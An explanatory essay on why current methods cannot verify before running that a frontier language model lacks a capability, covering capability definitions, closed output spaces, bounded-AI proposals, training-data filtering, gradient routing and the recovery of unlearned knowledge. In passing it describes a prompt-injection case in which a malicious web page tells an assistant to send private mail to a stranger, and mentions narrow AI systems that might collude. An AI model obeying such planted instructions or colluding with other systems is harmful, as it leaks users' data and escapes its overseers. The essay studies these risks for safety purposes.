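# Why no current method can verify that a frontier language model lacks a capability before running it

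## What would it mean to verify that a language model lacks a capability?

A large language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. By picking words one after another, it can answer questions, write software or carry on a conversation. A frontier language model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability of its time. Developers and governments want to know what these models can do. For some abilities, such as finding flaws in software or planning a laboratory experiment, they also want assurance that a given model cannot do the thing at all. That assurance is hard to get even when the model is available to test. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International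 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. A further question is whether anyone could give such assurance before running the model, and its terms need careful definition.

### How a language model is made and run

The core of a language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units arranged in layers. Numbers pass from one layer to the next, and each connection between units multiplies its number by a weight. Training, rather than an engineer, sets these weights, and they determine what the model computes.

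Training begins with pretraining, in which the network processes an enormous body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point it produces probabilities for the next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers don't specify that the network should learn grammar or arithmetic. If the text contains records of chess games, the network is trained to predict the next recorded move, and training favours weights that help with that.

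Developers then prepare the base model for use through post-training. They train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. According to the same report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A good part of what a model can do may therefore depend on decisions developers make late in the process.

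Running the model means computing forward passes. In one forward pass the network takes in a list of tokens and computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the distribution favors the highest-scoring tokens. The surrounding software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the list and runs the network again. A reply of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 forward passes, all with the same weights. Many recent models first write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that later passes take as input. Developers often add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts.

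Because an exponential is never zero, the formula gives every token some probability. Unless the software cuts off the least probable tokens, the model has some chance of producing any text, including a flawless game of chess. The same is true of a program that picks its tokens at random, so lacking a capability cannot mean having no chance of producing the right output.

### What counts as a capability

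Verifying that a model lacks a capability requires choosing how reliably it must perform a task to count as having the capability. This is true even of a harmless capability like playing legal chess, which only requires the model to follow the rules from the first move to the last, however badly it plays. If errors are independent, a model whose moves are legal 99% of the time gets through 40 moves without an illegal one in about 67% of games (0.99^40). At 99.9%, it does so in about 96% of games. *ChessArena* (2025), a chess testbed for language models, measures this ability through specific tasks. One task gives the model a board and a square, and asks it to name the piece there and list all its legal moves; for some items, the right answer is that there are none. Another asks for a single move and records the share of answers that are legal.

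How reliably a model succeeds does not quite settle whether it has a capability, because it can fail without attempting the task or succeed without doing it. A model that responds to a request for a chess move with an essay about openings has not shown that it cannot play. A model instructed to answer "e4" to any prompt will produce a legal first move for White, but this does not show that it can play. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) draws on an account by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin that deals with both cases. They hold that a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it would reliably succeed if it tried. "Tried" here means that aiming at the task is the best explanation of the output, and implies nothing about intentions. A rough behavioural test is whether the output changes when the relevant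 part of the input changes and stays the same when only the wording does. If a bishop is moved, a chess-playing model should take account of the new position, but its answer should stay the same if "your move" is replaced with "what do you play?"

Suppose post-training produced a model that no prompt could get to attempt chess. On this account, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to call such a model a chess player. This matters little in practice to anyone worried about misuse, since a small amount of further training can often undo a refusal.

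Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, which is an underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the gap with a student who passes a test by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from anxiety. It adds that researchers on language models have applied the distinction almost exclusively to cases like the cheat. Showing that a model lacks a capability, and not just that no one has seen it, requires ruling out cases like the anxious student. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such case, in which a base model may be unable to answer in the format that a test of reasoning about false beliefs requires, but may still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to the alternative answers.

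More runs do not necessarily close the gap. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human examinees, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, φ = θ + ε, where the errors average out to zero. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that language models break this assumption, because phrasing, sampling settings and context shift their scores systematically. For a test item i they write:

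φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε_i

In this equation, x_i stands for the features of the input, h for settings such as temperature, and c for the context. Averaging over a thousand chess games shrinks ε, but if the board notation confuses the model, averaging leaves s unchanged.

### Lacking it under which conditions?

A claim that a model lacks a capability is therefore incomplete unless it states the conditions. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), eleven models available in February 2026 played one another at chess, 40 games to a pair. On every turn the model received the position and the full record of moves, but no list of legal moves and no tools. After an illegal or malformed move, it was told only that the move was invalid. It then had up to three retries, and a fourth failure lost the game. Google's Gemini 3 models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per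 game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five, often more than ten. Whether those two can play legal chess depends on whether retries are allowed, since they could complete games with retries but would presumably have forfeited most of their games without them.

Whether a model has a capability also depends on the equipment attached to it. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model that follows instructions about playing style. A chess library tracks the board and only legal moves are scored, so every move the model plays is legal. With the same library, a program that picked moves at random would never break a rule either, but the ability to play legally would belong to the library rather than the program. Still, anyone deciding whether to release a system must consider what the model and its equipment can do together.

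*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a capability as the set of targets that a system can reach within stated budgets of work and bounds on its input. It distinguishes what the system stores from assistance it receives on a particular occasion. A list of legal moves in the prompt would count as assistance. A budget alone can sometimes establish that a model lacks a capability. For example, no model can write out a full game if it is allowed only one token of output.

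The choice of prompts also matters. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when a model's average score, over a distribution of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and survives small rewordings. A model that plays legal chess under only one prompt in a thousand probably lacks the capability by that standard, but has it by the conditional account if that prompt works reliably. Averages are useful for predicting how a model will serve ordinary users, but they are a poor way to rule out a capability, because a person who finds the prompt that works can keep using it.

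Further training is the hardest condition to specify. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or direct intervention on the model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which need explicit training. But anyone who holds the weights can train the model further, and if the amount of training is unlimited, the starting point hardly matters. Almost any sufficiently large network could be taught chess. The gap that training would have to close can be large. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) reports that a specialist chess language model outrated the general frontier models in its comparison by more than 450 points. A claim about the most a model could do must therefore state how much further training it allows for.

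Carro and colleagues list what an evaluator should specify, including the model's version and architecture, the mode of access, the settings, the tools, the inference budget and the prompting technique. If we add further training to that list, we can define a capability as something a model would reliably succeed at under some feasible way of prompting, equipping or further training it, where the speaker says which ways count.

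### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Under this definition, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds in at least one permitted set-up, so verifying that it lacks the capability means showing that it does not reliably succeed in any of them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe this difference in terms of bounds. A success gives a firm lower bound on what the model can do, but failures give no upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the model's best performance.

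The success has to be genuine, and a model can replay a memorised opening for a dozen moves without applying the rules. In the *Game Arena* matches with many retries, only about 10 to 20% of the retries typically came in the first half of the game, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute partly to memorised openings. A legal game that runs deep into unfamiliar positions is much better evidence, and a modest number of such games establishes for good that the model can play by the rules.

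Failures on some prompts cannot prove that a model lacks a capability, however many there are. After 300 independent games without a success, we can be 95% confident that the success rate in that set-up is below about 1%. That bound doesn't apply to a different prompt unless there is reason to think the two prompts are alike. Testing every prompt is impossible in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 prompts that are a thousand tokens long. A general argument could in principle cover all of them at once, just as the chess library guarantees a legal move in every position without anyone listing the positions. Whether anyone has such an argument for a frontier language model is disputed.

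Chess is also an easy example, because its rules define success. *From Grind to Grasp* calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. A good program for checking chess moves against the rules is nearly sound and complete. It is hard to imagine such a good test for planning a dangerous experiment, so the evaluator would have doubts about the grading as well as the prompts.

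### When one might want the answer, and how firm it could be

Verifying before running that a model lacks a capability means relying on the training recipe or the unrun weights. The recipe is all a developer has before training, and it consists of the data, the training objective, the architecture and the planned amount of computation. The weights exist once training ends. Pretraining itself involves forward passes, so "before running" here means before anyone has given the finished model a task and looked at its output. Later, the developer can run the model in controlled tests and decide whether to release it. If such tests cannot establish that a capability is absent, that is some reason to expect that less direct evidence cannot either. It is not conclusive, because the weights fix the probability of every output to every prompt and so in principle contain more information than any finite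 set of tests.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers learn what a system can do only by testing it, and that even testing sometimes fails to reveal this. They cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who described predicting a model's capabilities before training as "a fun guessing game". However, a prediction can be better than a guess without being a proof.

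A proof would show, from the recipe or the weights, that the model's rate of legal games stays below the stated threshold in every permitted set-up. A quantified probability would be a figure, such as a 2% chance that the model can play legal chess, from a method whose past probabilities roughly matched how often the predicted outcomes occurred. An informed expectation has reasons behind it but no known error rate. For example, Barnett and Thiergart find it plausible that a model will likely manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, but they say no one can currently justify this rigorously. Acting on an informed expectation is often sensible, but having one is not verification. A proof would count as verification, and a probability could too if it were low enough and the method's record were good enough.

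The thesis is that, as of December 2026, no method that works from the recipe or the finished weights, without running the model, can prove that a frontier language model lacks a given practical capability or give a well-tested low probability that the model has it. The permitted set-ups are the prompts, tools and further training that a competent user could apply in practice. "Practical" excludes tasks that no computer could perform and tasks that plainly exceed the budget, such as the chess game in one token.

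Current methods cannot verify that a frontier language model lacks a capability before the model is run. Capabilities can still be predictable. A person who knew that the training text held millions of recorded chess games would expect the model to play legal chess, and would probably be right. Models also do lack capabilities, no doubt very many of them, and for some other kinds of AI system, ruling out capabilities in advance works well. But a developer may correctly believe that a frontier language model cannot play legal chess and still have no way to establish this before asking it for a move.

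## For which AI systems can a capability be ruled out before they run?

### Three systems that cannot write a program

We can tell without running a handwritten-digit classifier that it cannot write a computer program that sorts a list of names. The usual textbook version is trained on MNIST, a public collection with 60,000 training images of digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. A small network takes in the 784 pixel values, passes them through a layer of about 100 units, and computes ten numbers, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The surrounding software then reports the digit with the highest number. Whatever values training gives the network's roughly 80,000 weights, the classifier can only output one of those ten digits, and none of them is a sorting program.

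A user could string together 3,000 of the classifier's answers to spell out a program of 1,000 characters, since three digits are enough to number any character on a keyboard. But the classifier has no memory from one image to the next. If the user shows it the right digits in the right order, it reads back a program that came from the user, much as the legal play in *CHSM8* came from the chess library. For the classifier itself to produce a program, the user would have to put a description of the task into the pixels, and the weights would have to turn that description into code. Nobody could check all 256^784 possible images, but training on pictures of digits gives no reason to expect any of them to work this way.

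The argument for a chess engine is similar. A conventional engine lists the legal moves, looks ahead through possible replies, scores the resulting positions and outputs the move with the best score. Many strong engines use a neural network for the scoring. Even if that network contained a lot of knowledge about programming, the engine would still output a move from the list, provided the software around the network works as intended.

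This argument does not require predicting which move the engine will choose. Keep The Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, points out that a top chess program may make moves no human could predict, yet it will not generally do anything but play chess. However, the argument cannot rule out skill at chess itself, such as an untested engine's ability to beat a grandmaster, because the list of legal moves includes the winning ones.

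AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a harder case. It takes a protein's amino-acid sequence, along with data on related proteins, and outputs positions in space for the protein's atoms. According to an explanation published by the National Academies, this is possible because proteins reuse a large but finite set of structural motifs, and particular amino-acid sequences go with particular motifs. Software like AlphaFold in effect recognises stretches of sequence that it has encountered before.

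AlphaFold's output for a medium-sized protein contains thousands of coordinates, easily enough to encode a short program if someone chose to read them that way. The form of the output therefore rules out less here than it does for the classifier. If the coordinates only go to software that draws molecules, they will not sort a list. If someone reads them as code instead, the argument that AlphaFold can't program has to rest on its training. It learned from protein sequences and structures, and an ability to program would not have reduced its error on any of them.

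### What carries the arguments

The most important condition in these arguments is a closed output space. An output space is closed for a given task if every possible output belongs to a set fixed in advance, and no member of that set would accomplish the task when the surrounding software uses it in the normal way. This condition matters most because it holds for every setting of the weights, so we can check it without knowing what the network learned. Further training cannot undo it unless someone also replaces the output layer or the software that reads the output.

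When a system has narrow training data and a well-understood objective, a weaker argument is available. Training favours whatever reduces the error, and a digit classifier does best by labelling every image correctly, which programming skill would not help it do. A network could in principle acquire a useless skill by accident, so this does not prove that the classifier can't program, but it would be strange to worry that it can.

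Limited computation and capacity matter least in ruling out a capability. They help with the digit classifier, which a laptop can train in minutes and which is too small to store much. But a strong chess engine may examine millions of positions a second, and nobody thinks this means it can write software.

A closed output space may not rule out a capability, however, if the model behind it is broad enough. Suppose a developer allowed a frontier language model to answer only "yes" or "no". No single answer would be a program. But a user could ask whether the first binary digit of a suitable program is a 1, add the answer to the next prompt, and continue digit by digit. At seven questions per character, a 1,000-character program would take 7,000 questions. The same method would not produce a program from the digit classifier, because its weights contain no knowledge of programming. The closed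 output space therefore proves that the classifier can't write a program in a single answer, but ruling out a long series of answers also depends on its narrow training.

A general-purpose language model normally meets none of these conditions. Its output is text, which can express a plan, a working program or an instruction to a tool that then acts on it. Its training data cover a vast range of subjects and usually include a lot of code. It uses an enormous amount of computation and has a correspondingly large capacity. Its objective is easy to state, but nobody has a good description of what a network must compute to predict all that text well. Unlike in the sorting example, skill at programming reduces the model's error, because some of the text is code.

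In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines narrow AI as AI that developers deliberately train for one task or a small set of tasks, and that needs retraining for new ones. Aguirre describes its scope as predictable, while the scope of general-purpose AI can be unpredictable; GPT-4 developed many capabilities that its trainers did not predict or intend. The contrast seems right, but Aguirre treats predictable scope as another way of defining narrow AI, so calling a system narrow is not evidence that it has limits. Showing that it does requires identifying a feature that imposes them, such as the output space or the data.

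### Harder cases

Most AI models work as parts of larger systems, and a limit on a part may not be a limit on the whole. AlphaFold cannot write a sorting program, but a language model that calls AlphaFold as a tool may well be able to. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, favour building systems out of restricted parts, and they are candid about this difficulty. Suppose that each part i satisfies a guarantee P_i about its own behaviour, and that G is the property that the whole system should have. Then in general:

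P_1 ∧ … ∧ P_n ⇏ G

Each component of a system can meet its own guarantee while the system as a whole fails to meet its guarantee. The main example from Hyland and colleagues is an assistant that reads private mail, browses untrusted web pages and sends messages. A malicious page could contain instructions to send the private mail to a stranger. If three separate components do the three jobs, no single component can leak the mail, but the system still can if information passes too freely between them. Hyland and colleagues propose controls on the connections, such as a checker that approves each transfer. They also say that the field needs theorems about when the guarantees for individual components still hold after the components are combined, and that without these theorems, modularity is only a rule of thumb.

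Aguirre treats the same fact as an advantage. *Engineering the future*, in his *Keep The Future Human*, proposes combining components, none of them close to human-level general intelligence, into a system that is both highly general and highly capable while people keep control of it. This may be a good way to build useful AI, but it also means that we can infer little about what the system can do from what its components can do.

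Restricting a model's outputs does not rule out a dangerous capability if the permitted outputs include dangerous ones. A model that outputs only amino-acid sequences for new proteins cannot write a sorting program in any ordinary sense, and the proof is as good as the one for the chess engine. But the worry about such a model is biological. Some amino-acid sequences are toxins, and the output format does not exclude them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 report, warns that narrow AI can pose significant risks. It also counts a model as general-purpose if it performs a wide enough range of distinct tasks within one field, such as structural biology.

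Restricting what a system can do helps somewhat. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests limiting an AI agent to the actions its specialty requires, such as driving a car or operating a drug-discovery robot. It also suggests training the agent on limited data or distilling it from a general model, which means training it to reproduce part of what that model does. The paper says these measures would not eliminate the risks and that narrow systems might collude. Distillation seems a weaker basis for ruling out a capability than training on measurements alone, because the system learns from a general model whose own limits nobody has established.

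People can be confident that a small language model lacks a capability without having any proof. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights and can take in about a thousand tokens at a time. Its output space is as open as that of any later model, yet hardly anyone believes that it could find a subtle security flaw in a large piece of software, whatever the prompt. It can't read the whole program at once, but it could read it in pieces with the help of a scaffold. Most of the confidence comes from years of people using GPT-2 and from the trouble that much larger successors had with similar work. That is good evidence, but it was not available before anyone ran the model. Aguirre reasonably lists small language models among the least problematic AI systems, but they belong there because they are weak, and nobody has worked out where their abilities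 end.

### Proposals to build only bounded systems

Some people have concluded that developers should build only systems whose limits they can establish. *A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is a plan for preventing AI from causing human extinction. Its first stage, Phase 0, is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and one of its conditions is that AI systems be bounded and predictable. The plan is based on the view that nobody can currently predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be before developing it. Miotti also discusses unpredictable capabilities and unbounded AI in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

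A digit classifier would easily meet a condition of this kind. If the condition requires showing before the first run that a model lacks certain capabilities, a frontier language model would not meet it, even if the model were harmless. The condition would in effect ban such models until someone finds a better method, which may be what its supporters want. In a June 2025 hackathon entry reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*, Gideon Daniel Giftson T complains that the plan's policies on capabilities "lack technical soundness", but proposes a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up, and so hardly disputes the underlying point.

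*Bounded AI might be viable* (Mateusz Bagiński, 2025) calls an AI system unbounded if we cannot put "justified upper bounds" on its capabilities that would rule out its causing a catastrophe. Whether a system is bounded therefore depends on what people can show about it as well as on what it can do. An unbounded system could become bounded without any change to its weights if someone found a convincing argument for such bounds.

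A system counts as Bounded AI only if its specification is enough to infer that using it will not cause unacceptable damage. The specification covers how large the system's effects could be, inside and outside its intended domain, and how easily people could interrupt them. Bagiński applies the term to the whole system, since a scaffold can expand what a model can do and monitoring can reduce it. The hope is that some range of capabilities is high enough to deliver most of the benefits of superintelligence and low enough to avoid the catastrophes, but Bagiński calls this a conjecture.

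Bagiński's existing example of such a system is AlphaFold. One proposed example is a laboratory assistant that reads the scientific literature and designs and runs drug experiments, but has no talent for persuasion and could not copy itself to another computer. Another is an AI software engineer that writes and tests programs but cannot plant vulnerabilities on purpose. Both would need to handle language or code, so unlike AlphaFold, neither would have a closed output space. Bagiński argues that a system can have one capability without another, and mentions that in early 2025 OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play tic-tac-toe optimally. But an observed failure does not set an upper bound on what a model can do, and Bagiński also says it isn't clear how long such gaps will last.

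One objection to all these proposals is that companies have a commercial reason to build general and autonomous systems, which are more useful in many settings, and to comply only with the wording of any restriction. Bagiński acknowledges this problem but argues that Bounded AI would reduce it, because a bounded system could still act autonomously within its domain. Governments could also require a specification of capability limits for high-risk uses. Aguirre replies that some of the most capable systems, including those for speech, images and scientific prediction, are already fairly narrow, and that waiting for safe general AI would preserve most of its benefits, though he admits that slower progress in medicine would be a real drawback.

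These replies show that narrow AI could be valuable, but they don't show that companies will settle for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that frontier systems have become more autonomous, general and intelligent, and that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always competitive in practice.

The other main objection is that useful and harmful skills are hard to separate. Bagiński calls a domain high-risk when the capabilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage, and says such domains are common. Software engineering is a clear example, since anyone who understands a vulnerability well enough to remove it could probably also insert one. The Singapore document describes "machine unlearning", which suppresses a trained model's abilities in chosen areas, and says it can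 make models safer, but with the loss of some beneficial uses.

Separation looks more promising where the harmful skill belongs to a different subject. Bagiński points out that a model pretrained for drug research need not learn about politics or society, knowledge that would help it manipulate people. That is plausible, but a model that reads papers and writes reports might still write something persuasive. The claim that it could not persuade anyone would depend almost entirely on what was missing from its training data.

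## Can the training data show what a model will be unable to do?

One argument that a model cannot do a task is that its training data contained no examples of it. By this reasoning, a model trained on text without any computer code would be unable to write a program. The argument requires that the corpus (the body of text used in training) really contains no examples, and that a model trained on such a corpus lacks the skill. If good prompts, search tools and further training count as permitted set-ups, the model must also lack the skill when someone supplies them.

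### What is in the corpus?

A frontier model's training data is far too large for anyone to read. Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 200,000 years to finish.

Outsiders usually know very little about what the training text contains. Stella Biderman, who leads the research group EleutherAI, told Fortune (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are "incredibly secretive" about their pretraining because of competition and copyright risks. Several developers say that they filter their data. OpenAI, for instance, stated that it had filtered harmful content, especially on hazardous biosecurity topics, out of the pretraining data for its 2025 open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) looked at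 such statements from frontier developers and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much it had removed, or how anyone had checked the result.

The developer is in a better position because it can search the corpus. With an exact search, it can confirm that a particular phrase is missing, but not that a topic is missing, since people can write about a topic without using any of the expected words, and those words also appear in texts on other topics. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of "virus", which may belong to virology or to computer security.

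Developers therefore use classifiers, usually small models trained to recognise text on a topic. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the target documents, though only 44% of the documents it flagged were on the topic. If one token in 10,000 of a 36-trillion-token corpus concerned the topic, even missing only 2% of those tokens would leave 72 million in place.

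It is also hard to tell how good a classifier is. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared six types of classifier on test documents written by a language model. The best scored 0.96 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. But when they combined it with a classifier that needed less compute in a two-step filter and trained a model on the remaining data, that model answered questions about harmful topics slightly better than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ from the synthetic ones.

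Even a cut-off date is hard to enforce. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a "vintage" language model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues filtered the corpus for anachronisms, but modern text can still get in through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. The finished model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's model, to judge talkie's answers, and a smaller version of talkie came out of this process "speaking in listicles".

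A model can learn a capability from small amounts of stray text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents with only occasional snippets of French, and could still get it to produce basic French with the right prompt.

### Does a missing topic mean a missing skill?

Vintage models give some idea of what would happen if a developer did have a corpus with no trace of a topic. Their training text dates from 1930 or earlier, before Python existed. Levine and colleagues tested a series of these models on HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions. The prompt included a few Python functions as examples, and the researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. For comparison, they gave the same test to models with the same architecture that they had trained on web text.

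The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, but they solved some problems. For example, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Every correct program was either a small edit like this or a single simple line, and Levine and colleagues say there is a long way to go before the ability is notable.

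This is fairly good evidence for the inference, at least for models of this size. As one might have predicted, a model trained on pre-1931 text was useless as a programmer. But it could still write some correct programs, and the absence of code from its training data would not have shown where the limit lay. The limit also moved as the vintage models improved slowly but steadily with scale. A little modern code may have leaked into the corpus, though the leaks that Levine and colleagues describe concern history. A more likely explanation for the correct programs is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. Inspecting the training data cannot rule out what a user might put in the prompt.

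A model can also infer a fact that no document in its training data states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 further training on the distances between well-known cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337", using about 5,000 examples for each place. One of the places was Paris, but no training example said so, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the labelled place. When asked which city a label stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no chain of thought, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They could also pick out a typical food from the right country, which took a further inference.

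In another experiment, each training example contained one or a few coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, at 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell from a fine-tuned model's probabilities which coin it had trained on.

If this happened in pretraining, deleting every statement of a dangerous fact might not be enough, because a model could infer the fact from indirect evidence scattered through the corpus. However, these experiments made the inference easy. GPT-3.5 already knew a lot about Paris and only had to connect that knowledge with a label, and the training set was almost entirely clues. Performance was unreliable on harder tasks. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage anything similar where it mattered for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four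 tasks where they compared the two, and models have improved a lot since then. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) combines these results with the later finding that models can infer and describe the behaviour that fine-tuning is teaching them.

Training data can teach a model things that seem unrelated to the data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in open-weight models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining replies and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

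The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, and in the most favourable set-up the student did so in 97.9%. But this student had trained with an opening instruction that called it ChatGPT. When the instruction called it Qwen instead, it mentioned wolves in 0.9% of its answers. The effect also vanished when the researchers updated all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to them. Pretraining updates all the weights, so it is doubtful that the same thing happens there. The trait was also a preference rather than a skill. Subliminal learning is a good reason not to rely on reading the data to predict a model's traits, but it is only weak evidence that a model could acquire a hidden ability to program.

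### What filtering can remove

The best evidence for controlling the data comes from training the same model from scratch with and without a topic. *Deep Ignorance* did this with models that had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The topic was biology that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. The stricter of the two main filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

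O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions with four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. The model trained on unfiltered data scored 43%, and the one trained on strictly filtered data scored 35%. In a harder version, the models did not see the options together, and the researchers compared the probabilities they gave to each answer separately. Filtering lowered the score on this version from 36% to 24%, no better than guessing. Average performance on general tests hardly changed, at 56.1% without the filter and 55.5% with it.

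The harder version is probably the better guide to what the models know. On the original benchmark, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers had already dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues in the options may have remained.

The study at Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data, and the score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because it removes a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so the result is little evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knew the subject well.

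Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. They filtered out medical content because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and wrote that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". It was slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects. The effect of filtering grew with model size, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models can learn from the few examples the filter misses.

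A related approach keeps the sensitive text in the corpus but confines what the network learns from it. Training on a passage about the chosen topic updates mainly or only a reserved part of the network, which the developer can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tried this on virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights. After deletion and some retraining on virology text, the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) was 0.182 higher than normal on biothreat-related text and 0.032 higher on general text.

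This method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Ordinary filtering would have left the model with everything it could learn from the 144 million. They also tried to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, and their method left less of it than filtering did at any given level of general performance.

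Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable modules in one network. Their model of 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and a developer could switch each one on or off independently. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject. In tests on models of up to 5 billion weights, the gap between the full and reduced versions widened with size. Anthropic's summary of this work, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, says that nobody has tried the method at frontier scale and that the evaluations measured only how well the models predicted text.

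Developers of biological models have excluded data from training. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained versions of another protein model, ESM-2, with and without viral proteins to measure what such exclusions achieve (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026). The versions ranged from 8 million to 3 billion weights.

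Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral protein sequences and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. On a separate task, predicting mutation effects, the damage was clear only in the two largest models, and most of it came from one family of viruses. As size increased from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered models gained 36% as much on viral mutations as the unfiltered models did, even though they had seen no viral proteins. Some of what a model learns from other proteins evidently carries over to viral ones. So even in a specialised system with well-labelled data, leaving out a category weakened the ability without eliminating it.

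### How much comes back

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, so it matters how long the effects of filtering last. Filtering is usually compared with machine unlearning, which suppresses knowledge after a model has learned it. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearning removes information or only hides it. They fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. On these, the models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Since the fine-tuning data did not contain the answers, much of the information must still have been in the weights.

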